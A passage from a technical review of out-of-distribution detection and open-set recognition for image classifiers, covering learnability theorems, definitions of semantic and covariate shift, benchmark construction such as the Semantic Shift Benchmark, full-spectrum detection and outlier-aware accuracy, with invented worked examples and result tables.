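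Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the broader meaning in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They count both new classes and familiar classes with a changed appearance as OOD, and test their detector on both. Flagging a drawing of a dog is therefore correct in their tests of changed appearance, but an error by Zhang and colleagues' standard.

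### When the task can be learned

Even with an agreed definition, a detector may have no way to succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to do well although it trains only on known data. In their setting, the training examples come from a known distribution with K classes. Test inputs come from a mixture, in which a share α is unknown and the rest is known. The algorithm has to sort each test input into one of the K classes or into an extra class for unknowns. Its risk is

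R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is the average error on known inputs and R_out the average error on unknown ones. The algorithm does not know α in advance.

In this theory, a domain is a pair of distributions, one known and one unknown, and the algorithm might face any domain in a given set. The task is learnable for that set if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

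Their first impossibility theorem states that the task is not learnable if the set contains all possible domains, because some unknown inputs then look just like known ones. In an extreme, invented case, the known class is huskies and the unknowns are wolves that look identical to huskies in photographs. If 10% of test images show wolves, the best rule is to accept everything, which gives a risk of 0.1. If 90% show wolves, the best rule is to reject everything, which also gives 0.1. But the training data are the same photographs of huskies in both cases, however many there are, so the algorithm has to use the same rule for both. Accepting everything gives a risk of 0.9 in the second case, and accepting half the images at random gives 0.5 in both.

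In a second theorem, Fang and colleagues showed that the task can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both known and unknown. If the known inputs could take infinitely many forms, a finite training set leaves gaps where unknowns might fall. Limiting the classifier's complexity, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, does not solve this. In a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC, so the problem is not just that α is unknown.

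Fang and colleagues proved that learning is possible under stricter conditions. If there are only finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that, for each known distribution and any margin, however small, a single classifier can come within that margin of both the lowest error on the known inputs and the lowest error on every unknown distribution that might accompany them.

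Suppose, for example, that each image has one feature, with the value 0 for known images and, for unknowns, 5 in one domain and −5 in another. A classifier that accepts everything on one side of a threshold can separate known images from unknowns in either domain, but no single threshold works for both. A classifier that accepts an interval, say from −2 to 2, works for both, so the condition holds. The slab in Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine has the same advantage over a single flat boundary.

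Fang and colleagues define far OOD as the case in which every unknown input is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible known input. They show that the task is learnable under this assumption with a suitable classifier. Their examples of near-OOD tasks include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and they suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap between known and unknown inputs and may not be learnable.

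In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability to let the amount of training data needed depend on the domain, without requiring one limit for all domains. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs did not guarantee learnability. If the two are more than τ apart, however, the paper's general method amounts to accepting every input within τ of some training example and rejecting the rest. This rule never accepts an unknown, and the share of known inputs it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. If the known inputs also fit within a region of limited size, one amount of training data is enough for all domains.

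This resembles the reasoning behind open space risk, where a classifier should recognise a class only near its training examples. The guarantee depends heavily on the unknowns, because someone has to know that the gap exists, and training data from the known classes cannot reveal it. OpenOOD's far group does not establish the gap either, because the benchmark sorts datasets by content or difficulty, not by a minimum distance between images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because real data and the benchmarks happen to have favourable properties of this kind.

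## Semantic-shift detection: unknowns defined by class, whatever their source

Semantic-shift detection means flagging an input because its class is new, not because it differs from the training data in some other way. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of a ship is unknown whichever dataset it comes from, but a photograph of a dog at night is not, because its class is known. The term describes a goal more than a separate research community. Researchers in open-set recognition and OOD detection have both adopted it, and have mostly contributed formal definitions of a new class and benchmarks that change the class while keeping other differences small.

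### Three formal definitions

In the definitions below, X is an input such as an image, and Y is its class label, which some papers write as C. P is the training distribution and P′ is the test distribution. In covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and test, but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same, as with the car at night.

The survey by Yang and colleagues uses the condition P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) for semantic shift. A new class meets this condition because its probability rises from zero, but a change in the frequency of known classes also meets it, as in the earlier example of a test set containing only CIFAR-10's dogs. The survey excludes such cases only through its separate rule against overlapping labels. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat changes in class frequency as a separate category, label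 shift.

Wang and colleagues begin with a different definition, the reverse of covariate shift: P(C|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. Images of a new class cannot strictly satisfy this. If the training data contained no ships, adding ships to the test data changes P(X). P(X) could stay fixed only if the same images had already been in the training data under other labels, as can happen if ornithologists decide that one species of bird is really two. But no detector could flag this change, because the inputs have not changed.

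The most common approach is to compare lists of labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) requires that the test and training labels do not overlap, so every test class had probability zero in training. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition. This condition correctly excludes a change in class proportions alone and includes the ships, but it describes a set containing only unknowns. Jaziri and colleagues' version is more convenient for a stream that mixes known and unknown classes, because it defines the unknown labels as the test labels that are not training labels.

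| What changes | Is P(Y) different? | Is P(X) fixed while the labels given X change? | Are there labels absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proportions of cats and dogs | yes | no | no |
| Photographs of ships appear | yes | no | yes |
| One known species becomes two, with the same photographs | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last column gives the intended answer for both the changed proportions and the ships. But its answers depend entirely on the list of labels, and Adaloglou and colleagues warn that label names in large datasets can be incomplete, unreliable or arbitrarily defined.

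### Semantic and covariate attributes

Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues offer a more useful definition, based on a simple model of how images arise. A hidden variable z determines both a set of attributes y¹ to y^L and the image x:

z ~ p(z),  yⁱ ~ p(yⁱ | z),  x ~ p(x | z)

where "~" means "is drawn from". An attribute can be as simple as colour or texture, or as specific as the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes, Y_S, are those that fix the class. The covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary freely without changing it. Semantic shift then means that p(Y_S) differs between training and test, and covariate shift means that p(Y_C) does.

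For a classifier of bird species, the semantic attributes might include bill shape and wing pattern, and the covariate attributes lighting and background. A new species photographed in the usual forest is a purely semantic shift, a known species photographed over the sea at dusk is a purely covariate shift, and a new species photographed over the sea at dusk is both. The earlier pair of definitions cannot describe this last case, because each holds fixed what the other changes. The model also removes the problem with P(X). In a purely semantic shift, the images can change, as they must if the birds have a new kind of bill, as long as lighting and background keep their usual distribution.

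The formula still needs the extra condition that an unknown's semantic attributes match no known class, because a test set with more gulls and fewer sparrows has a different distribution of bill shapes but no new species.

Which attributes count as semantic depends on the task. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that a picture's background is a covariate when the task is to recognise objects, but not when it is to recognise scenes. Wang and colleagues accept that no single framing of distribution shift is best. They defend theirs by arguing that training pushes a classifier to separate the semantic attributes and ignore the covariate ones, so it should react differently to changes in each.

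Similar ideas had appeared earlier. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of the features that distinguish the classes. One of its tests uses the five most common categories of HuffPost news stories as known classes and the other 36 as unknowns.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) reports an early attempt to separate the two shifts in images. It uses DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes, each shown in several styles. The known data were photographs of 173 classes, and there were three sets of unknowns: photographs of the other 172 classes, sketches of the 173 known classes, and sketches of the other 172. Across the four detection methods tested, new classes alone were the hardest to detect and new classes in a new style were the easiest. If this holds generally, taking unknowns from a very different dataset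 makes a test easier for reasons that have little to do with recognising new classes.

### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark ranks ImageNet classes

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure how well detectors respond to new classes specifically. It has four parts, covering ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. In each, they sorted the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones in meaning.

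For ImageNet, the known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. The unknowns come from the other classes in ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of the full ImageNet database with about 11,000 classes. The database's classes form a tree, in which an elephant, for example, is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance between two classes is the number of steps between them along the tree. Vaze and colleagues ranked the candidate classes by their total distance to all 1,000 known classes, then selected 1,000 distant classes as the easy set and 1,000 closer ones as the hard set.

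For example, in a small invented tree, the root divides into animals and vehicles, and the animals divide into dogs and birds. The known classes are four breeds of dog (Labrador, poodle, collie and husky) and one vehicle, the truck. A beagle is two steps from a Labrador, one up to "dogs" and one down. It is five steps from a truck, three up to the root and two down.

| Candidate | Steps to each of the four known dogs | Steps to the truck | Total |
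|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Sparrow | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Van | 5 | 2 | 22 |

The beagle has the lowest total and should be the hardest to detect, which seems right. The van has the highest total, so it ranks as the easiest, even though it resembles a truck much more closely than the sparrow resembles any known class. This happens because the total counts four dogs and only one truck. ImageNet-1K has more than 100 dog classes, so the real ranking may be similarly skewed.

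The tree itself is another weak point. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Recognition* (2025) describes the original ImageNet taxonomy as noisy and inconsistent, with overlapping classes and multiple paths, with no clear correct one. The number of steps between two classes can depend on which path is used.

### How it ranks birds, cars and aircraft

For birds, the benchmark uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these labels by species gives a 200-by-312 matrix of how often each attribute appears in each species. Many entries lie between 0 and 1, because a bird's appearance varies with its age and sex, and its pose can hide some features.

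Vaze and colleagues scaled each row to length 1 and measured the similarity of two species by multiplying their rows entry by entry and adding the results. Two species with identical profiles score 1, and two with no attributes in common score 0. For each unknown species, they used only its highest similarity to any known species. This avoids the problem with the van, which under this measure would count as hard because it has one close relative.

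Here is an invented case with three attributes. The rows already have length 1.

| Species | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Known species B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Unknown species U | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unknown species V | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The similarity of U to A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to B is 0.64. V has a similarity of 0.64 to A and 0.36 to B. The ranking uses the larger value for each species, 0.96 for U and 0.64 for V, so U is the harder species to detect.

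Vaze and colleagues randomly sampled a million possible sets of known species and kept the one that gave the most difficult unknowns. Scores on this test are therefore likely to be lower than on a typical random split of the same birds.

The aircraft labels already form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. An easy unknown comes from a manufacturer with no aircraft among the known classes. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known class but belongs to a different family. A hard one is a new variant in a known family, such as an A330-300 when the A330-200 is known.

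For cars, the ranking relies on class names, which consist of a make, model, type and year. A car that differs from a known one only in its year counts as hard, and one that shares only the make counts as easy. Vaze and colleagues found cars the most difficult to rank, because the names do not always reflect how different two cars look. They also merged the medium and hard groups because they found them so similar.

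### Easy and hard results

The table shows AUROC for a standard classifier with the maximum logit score, which uses the largest logit rather than the largest softmax probability. The hard group includes both medium and hard classes. The figures for birds, aircraft and ImageNet come from Vaze and colleagues, and those for cars come from Wang and colleagues, who later repeated the tests.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
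|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 100 | 32 | 68 | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 98 | 76 | 22 | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | 50 | 20 | 30 | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% |

In all four parts, unknowns closer in meaning to the known classes were harder to detect. On ImageNet, the two methods tested scored 5 to 6 points lower on close unknowns than on distant ones, about ten times the drop from adding thousands of random classes to increase openness.

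The gap is wider for the other three datasets, at 8 to 12 points. Attributes and product names may be a better guide to what looks alike than summed distances in a tree, but this is only a guess, because these datasets also differ from ImageNet in size and subject. The smaller tests are also less precise. The hard group for cars has 923 images, while each group of ImageNet unknowns has 50,000.

Wang and colleagues obtained figures for birds and aircraft within half a point of the original ones. On ImageNet they measured 80.3% for the easy classes and 75.1% for the hard ones. These are slightly higher than the original figures, but the gap between easy and hard classes is similar.

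### From new species to new kingdoms

A division into easy and hard is fairly coarse. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses seven levels, based on iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, which biologists group into genera, families, orders and so on. The distance of an unknown species, in hops, is the number of levels one has to climb to reach a group that also contains a known species.

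They trained one set of classifiers on 745 species of birds and another on 1,501 species of insects. The table shows the unknowns for the bird classifiers.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a known bird | Unknown species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 |
| 2 | family | 180 |
| 3 | order | 170 |
| 4 | class (birds) | 94 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 |
| 6 | kingdom (animals) | 2,972 |
| 7 | none (plants and fungi) | 4,607 |

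To create the first four groups, Lang and colleagues worked down the taxonomy from larger taxonomic groups to smaller ones. At each level they set some aside as unknown but always kept a closely related one for training, so that every unknown was exactly the intended distance from its nearest known species. They also kept the taxonomic groups with the most images for training. The dataset was large enough to train the networks from scratch, so no earlier training could have exposed them to the unknown species. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet would have required removing 269 classes of wild animals that might overlap with the test.

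AUROC generally rose with distance. It was only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects when the unknown species belonged to a known genus. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap", because the network tends to classify a new species as a similar known one with high confidence. The two studies' bird figures are not directly comparable, partly because Vaze and colleagues' bird classifier was much more accurate on its known species (86% against 67%).

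The one exception to the trend was that AUROC fell between six and seven hops, so plants and fungi were harder to detect than the more distant animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which makes them look familiar to the network. If so, distance in the taxonomy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an image is to a classifier. The researchers treat it only as a proxy for visual similarity.

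Lang and colleagues also trained networks on the same photographs with coarser labels. A network trained only to distinguish bird genera had an AUROC of 76.0% on species from new genera. One trained on families reached 77.4% on new families, and one trained on orders reached 73.2% on new orders. In every case, finer training labels gave better results, and species labels gave the best. Species labels, if available, are therefore the better choice even for detecting only new orders of birds. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the link between classification accuracy and detection, since the finer labels also made the networks more accurate.

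Finding a training method that helps at every distance is harder. One of their methods discourages the network from encoding a bird's genus, family or order, to encourage it to rely on details specific to each species. This raised AUROC from 68.0% to 69.9% for unknown birds in known genera, but lowered it for more distant unknowns. A single average over all new classes could hide both effects.

### What counts as a new class?

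The main objection to semantic-shift detection is that whether a class is new depends on the chosen taxonomy and its level of detail. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on two classes, one showing Labradors and the other British Shorthair cats. It then receives pictures of a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both animals are unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if the classes are dogs and cats. The training images could be the same in either case, so no detector can work out the right answer from the images alone.

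Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky illustrate the same problem with a classifier that distinguishes dogs from vehicles. The network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would be a familiar class with a new appearance. They excluded such ambiguous candidates from their benchmark.

Vaze and colleagues reply that the ambiguity mostly disappears in datasets that cover one kind of thing in detail. All the classes in CUB are species of bird, so they differ along what they call a single "axis of semantic variation". Labelled photographs of 100 species leave little doubt about what separates the classes, and another species is clearly a new class. The usual small benchmarks are much more ambiguous, because a network might separate a few very different classes by low-level features unrelated to meaning.

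This argument works well for the bird test but less well for the cars, where last year's version of a known convertible counts as a new class although many people would call it the same car. It also does not cover the ImageNet part of the benchmark, whose classes differ in level of detail. Lang and colleagues rejected ImageNet for their study partly for this reason.

Long and colleagues take a different approach and ask which new classes a classifier could possibly detect, given its training labels. In their basic model, each known class i is a round cloud of points in feature space with its centre at μᵢ, and the classifier is linear. They define the semantic difference space as

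S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

which contains every direction that one can build from the differences between class centres. They prove that, once training has converged, the classifier responds only to differences within S. If a new class differs from a known one only in other directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, however different the images look.

Suppose each image has three features: ear shape, coat length and background brightness. The known classes are cats, centred at (0, 0, 5), and dogs, centred at (4, 0, 5). The difference between them is (−4, 0, 0), so S contains only ear shape. A new breed of dog with longer hair, centred at (4, 3, 5), differs from the known dogs only in coat length, so the classifier cannot detect it. Now suppose the training labels divide the dogs into two breeds, centred at (4, 0, 5) and (4, 2, 5). Their difference is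 (0, 2, 0), so S now includes coat length as well, and the new breed can affect the outputs, though a detector may still miss it. With k known classes, S has at most k − 1 independent directions, so a classifier with few classes may be unable to detect many kinds of novelty.

By this standard, an unseen breed of dog is a reasonable unknown for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, whose classes include many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, where all dogs share one label. The same argument applies to a sketch of a dog, because style lies outside S if the known classes do not differ in style. Long and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear classifiers, assuming that the inputs vary independently. Real networks do not fit the theory perfectly, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that many detectors respond strongly to changes in appearance that should not matter.

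Defining fair unknowns by what a classifier can detect also creates a practical problem, because users may need it to detect more. Lang and colleagues mention apps that distinguish poisonous mushrooms from similar-looking edible ones, which must not mistake a new and possibly dangerous species for a safe one. If the training labels were too coarse to require the details that distinguish the new species, it might lie outside S. Long and colleagues' criterion would then exclude it from a benchmark, and the score would improve without the app becoming any safer. Training on more detailed labels would be a better response, and it did improve detection in Lang and colleagues' experiments.

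## How the three tasks relate, and whether a known class in a new style counts as unknown

Researchers largely agree that open-set recognition should reject inputs from new classes and sort the rest into known classes. They disagree about OOD detection, because "a different distribution" can mean new classes, new appearances or both. Published accounts of how the tasks relate differ mainly in which of these meanings they use, so a known class in a new style counts as unknown in some accounts but not in others.

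### Five accounts of the relation

In their survey, Yang and colleagues treat coping with changes in lighting, camera or style as part of a classifier's job in most applications. They therefore count an input as out of distribution only if no known label fits it, which makes open-set recognition and OOD detection the same problem, semantic-shift detection. The two fields differ in where the unknowns in a test come from, whether a method may train on extra data, and how many kinds of task and method they cover, but none of these differences affects which inputs a detector should reject. The survey uses a separate name, sensory anomaly detection, for detecting a change in appearance alone, as in finding defects on a production line or spotting forged artworks.

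Vaze and colleagues take the word "distribution" more literally. In their view, any change in the inputs, even in low-level features, changes the distribution, so OOD detection covers every kind of shift, while open-set recognition covers only new classes. They separate the two partly for practical reasons, to study the recognition of new classes apart from responses to low-level differences. They acknowledge that the two fields already share many test datasets.

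Two of these researchers, Sagar Vaze and Kai Han, later divided the tasks differently. With Hongjun Wang, they argue that open-set recognition has a clear target, whereas it is unclear which shift OOD benchmarks are meant to capture. They therefore assign semantic shift to open-set recognition and leave covariate shift to OOD detection. Their tests for covariate shift use ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes) and Waterbirds (birds from CUB pasted onto new backgrounds). All the classes are known, but the detector should still flag the images. Their division is better read as a proposal than as a description of the field, since most OOD tests use new classes, including the same paper's six tests on CIFAR-10.

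Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi (2022), in *3DOS*, separate three tasks for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. They define OOD detection as rejecting inputs with any shift, and semantic novelty detection as rejecting only new categories, whatever the inputs look like. Open-set recognition also requires classifying the known inputs, so a model trained without labels, which never predicts a class, can do OOD detection but not open-set recognition. In one of their tests, the detector is trained on computer-made models of chairs, shelves, doors, sinks and sofas, then given scans of real objects, with noise and missing parts. It should accept a scanned chair and reject a scanned toilet, although neither looks much like the training data.

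A fifth account distinguishes the tasks by the size of the shift. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) suggests that open-set recognition implicitly assumes a fairly small shift between known and unknown classes. OOD detection covers a wider range, from classes similar to the known ones to extreme anomalies, and its unknowns may come from a different source or context.

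| Account | Does OOD detection flag a new class in a familiar style? | Does it flag a known class in a new style? | What sets open-set recognition apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | yes | usually not | research customs |
| Vaze and colleagues | yes | yes | it concerns new classes only |
| Wang and colleagues | no, open-set recognition does | yes | it concerns new classes only |
| Alliegro and colleagues | yes | yes | it concerns new classes only, and classifies known inputs |
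| Karunanayake and colleagues | yes | no | its unknowns are closer to the known classes |

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, and the most common OOD tests cannot settle it. A house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier has both a new class and a new appearance, so a detector should flag it under any of the five accounts. The accounts differ only on tests that change just the class or just the appearance, or that mix the conventions of the two fields.

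### Benchmarks that fit neither custom

CIFAR+10 is a standard open-set recognition test whose unknowns come from a second dataset. The classifier trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, for example airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and the unknowns are ten CIFAR-100 classes, such as bicycles, bees and porcupines. A variant, CIFAR+50, uses 50 unknown classes. Both count as open-set tests, so taking the unknowns from another dataset is not enough to make a test an OOD test.

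Zhang and colleagues use the same two datasets for OOD detection, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and CIFAR-100 as near OOD. The classifier has more known classes here, but the known and unknown images are related in the same way, since both datasets come from Tiny Images.

For ImageNet, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use largely the same test images. Vaze and colleagues use their hard ImageNet-21K-P classes to test open-set recognition, while OpenOOD uses a version of the same set as near OOD. These unknowns come from "the same dataset" as the known classes only if one considers ImageNet-1K part of the larger ImageNet-21K-P, rather than a separate dataset.

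| Test | Same named dataset? | Same larger collection? | Usual name of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four CIFAR-10 classes against ten from CIFAR-100 | no | yes | open-set recognition |
| All of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | no | yes | OOD detection |
| ImageNet-1K against other ImageNet-21K-P classes | arguable | yes | both |

Images from the same dataset therefore don't necessarily share a source, and images that share a source can come from different datasets. In these three tests, the datasets have different names but their images share a source. DomainNet, which *Generalized ODIN* used to separate the two kinds of shift, is a single dataset with both photographs and sketches. A random split of its images by class would keep the styles balanced, but a split by style would not.

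The survey's account fits these cases best. If both fields study the same problem, we would expect them to share tests, and customs can have exceptions. The account by Vaze and colleagues also fits, because it counts every open-set test as an OOD test too. The division proposed by Wang and colleagues would move CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to open-set recognition, along with much of the work on near OOD. Alliegro and colleagues would classify a test by what the researchers measure. It covers semantic novelty detection if they report only AUROC, and open-set recognition if they also score the classification of known inputs. The account based on degree fits worst, because bees and porcupines are not close to trucks.

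A test can have other flaws even when its known and unknown classes come from the same source. Vaze and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then adapted to ImageNet-1K. It detected unknowns better than its accuracy on the known classes would predict, but its pretraining had included those unknown classes.

### Should a classifier accept a known class in a new style?

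Researchers still disagree on whether a known class in a new style counts as unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats ImageNet-R as a shift to detect, so a detector should reject its painted and sculpted dogs. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes ImageNet-R among the known inputs, so a detector should accept them. A score that perfectly separates ImageNet-R from ordinary photographs would do very well in the first test and could fail badly in the second.

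The argument for accepting such images is that they have a correct label, which a good classifier should find. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu, calls generalising beyond the training distribution the primary goal of machine learning. A detector that rejects every unfamiliar style works against that goal. If a network learns to recognise dogs in drawings but the detector rejects every drawing, the user gains nothing.

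The argument for rejecting images of known classes in a new style is that classifiers often get them wrong. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The model labelled only 18% of the images correctly, whereas a ResNet-50 typically gets about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images right. If a detector accepts all the corrupted images, most of the labels the user receives will be wrong, so a user who needs a reliable label is not much better off than with an unknown class.

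High-risk uses make the second argument stronger. Under the survey by Yang and colleagues, some medical classifiers and privacy-sensitive applications may reject any change in their inputs. However, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which shares three authors with the survey, includes a medical test with the opposite rule. Its classifier learns to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in the Valencia region of Spain. X-rays from two other sources, one of them a medical school in Hannover, count as known because the system is meant to work across hospitals and machines.

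A hospital could reasonably combine these two positions by rejecting scans from unfamiliar machines until someone has shown that the classifier is accurate on them, and accepting them afterwards. The benchmark gives only partial evidence of such accuracy, because all 375 X-rays from the two outside sources show infections and so cannot be used to test for false alarms on healthy patients from those sources. The benchmark also counts 544 COVID CT scans as unknown. If one of them shows an infection, its diagnosis matches a known class and only the type of scan is new. It is then hard to explain why the X-ray from Hannover counts as known and the CT scan does not.

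A compromise is to accept a shifted image only if the classifier labels it correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this failure detection and contrast it with new-class detection, where every image of a known class counts as in-distribution. They argue that a detector should not be penalised for rejecting an image that the classifier mislabels. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, describes the field as gradually moving towards failure detection.

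Failure detection probably comes closest to what users want, but its results are harder to compare because the right decision depends on the classifier as well as the image. If one network recognises a blurred dog and another does not, the image should be accepted for the first network and rejected for the second. A more accurate network therefore has a different set of images to reject, and its AUROC might fall only because its remaining mistakes are harder to detect.

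### Full-spectrum detection

In full-spectrum OOD detection, class alone determines whether an image counts as unknown. The test set has four groups: ordinary images of known classes, images of known classes with a changed appearance, near unknowns and far unknowns. The detector should accept the first two groups and reject the others.

In one of the original benchmarks, the classifier trains on the handwritten digits of MNIST. House numbers from SVHN count as known because they show the same ten digits, though they count as unknown in a test on CIFAR-10. The near unknowns include images of letters and clothing with backgrounds like those of MNIST. These images look more like the training images than the house numbers do, so a detector that relies on appearance tends to rank them as more familiar than the house numbers. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the energy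 score, which combines all the logits into one number, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), failed to separate known from unknown images in the MNIST benchmark.

This invented example shows how much the rule matters. A cat-and-dog classifier receives twelve images, and a detector gives them these scores.

| Images | Scores | Classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four photographs of cats and dogs | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | all correct |
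| Four drawings of cats and dogs | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | correct for the first two only |
| Four photographs of foxes | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | no correct label exists |

The scores stay the same in the next table, and only the rule for the drawings changes.

| Rule | Images to accept | Images to reject | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, without drawings | photographs of cats and dogs | foxes | 100% |
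| Full-spectrum detection | photographs and drawings of cats and dogs | foxes | 81% |
| Every shift counts as unknown | photographs of cats and dogs | drawings and foxes | 100% |
| Failure detection | all correctly labelled images | foxes and wrongly labelled drawings | 97% |

Under the full-spectrum rule, eight known images and four foxes make 32 pairs. The detector ranks the photograph as more familiar than the fox in all 16 pairs that include a photograph, but it ranks the drawing as more familiar in only 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of the 16 that include a drawing. It therefore gets 26 out of 32 pairs right, or 81%. The classifier also mislabels two of the drawings, so the score is lower partly because the detector rejects images that a cautious user would want it to reject.

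The paper that introduced the setting also proposes a score that tries to cancel out style. It assumes that an image's features divide into a semantic part x_s and a style part x_n, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). It follows that

log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

The method estimates p(x) from the network's last features and p(x_n) from the means and standard deviations of its first layer's outputs, which mostly reflect style. For example, a house number might have log p(x) = −16 and log p(x_n) = −10, while a letter in the style of MNIST has −14 and −4. Judged by p(x) alone, the letter is more familiar. Subtracting log p(x_n) gives the house number −6 and the letter −10, which correctly ranks the house number as more familiar. The method's assumption that style and content are independent is doubtful for many real images, since the two often go together.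 Ships usually appear with water, for instance, so correcting for the blue of the sea would also remove some evidence of a ship.

### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate shift, but they also recognise that classifiers should ideally cope with it. To measure both, they introduced outlier-aware accuracy (OAA). At a given threshold, a decision counts as correct in two cases:

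- The detector accepts an image and the classifier labels it correctly.
- The detector rejects a shifted image that the classifier labels incorrectly.

OAA is the number of correct decisions divided by the number of test images. The table applies it to the eight cat and dog images from the example above, leaving out the foxes because the measure is meant for shifts in appearance.

| Threshold | Accepted with a correct label | Rejected drawings with a wrong label | OAA |
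|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.78 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 25% |

A threshold of 0.78 separates the photographs from the drawings perfectly, which is ideal for detecting a change of style. But its OAA is only 75%, because the detector rejects two drawings that the classifier labelled correctly. OAA is highest at a threshold of 0.50, where the detector keeps those two and rejects the other drawings.

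Wang and colleagues average OAA over many thresholds so that they can compare detectors without choosing a single threshold. The average over the four thresholds in the table is only 69%, even though the detector makes no mistakes at its best threshold, because it includes impractical thresholds that accept or reject nearly everything. The average also depends on which thresholds are included.

Their results on ImageNet nevertheless show why accuracy should be part of the measure. For a standard classifier, the ranking of three scores reverses.

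| Score | AUROC for flagging ImageNet-C | AUROC for flagging ImageNet-R | Average OAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.6% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| Maximum logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 65.8% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 65.5% |

The energy score is the best of the three at detecting covariate shift (a change in appearance) but the worst at balancing detection against correct labels. The differences in OAA are well under one point, so they do not establish that MSP is better, but they suggest that a clear lead in detecting covariate shift may not help someone who wants correct answers.

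### Full-spectrum results in 2026

Zhang and colleagues found that full-spectrum detection was a significant challenge for all the methods they tested, although training on artificially varied images helped. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports standard and full-spectrum results for methods that work on an already trained classifier, and full-spectrum detection is still difficult for them. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over five sets of unknowns, with a separate column for the hardest set.

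| Method | Standard, average | Full-spectrum, average | Full-spectrum, SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 87.5% | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| ReAct, which caps unusually high feature values | 88.1% | 60.9% | 47.3% |
| ASH, which removes many small feature values and enlarges the rest | 90.5% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| RAS, which gives every image the same set of feature values in its own order | 89.5% | 63.6% | 47.4% |

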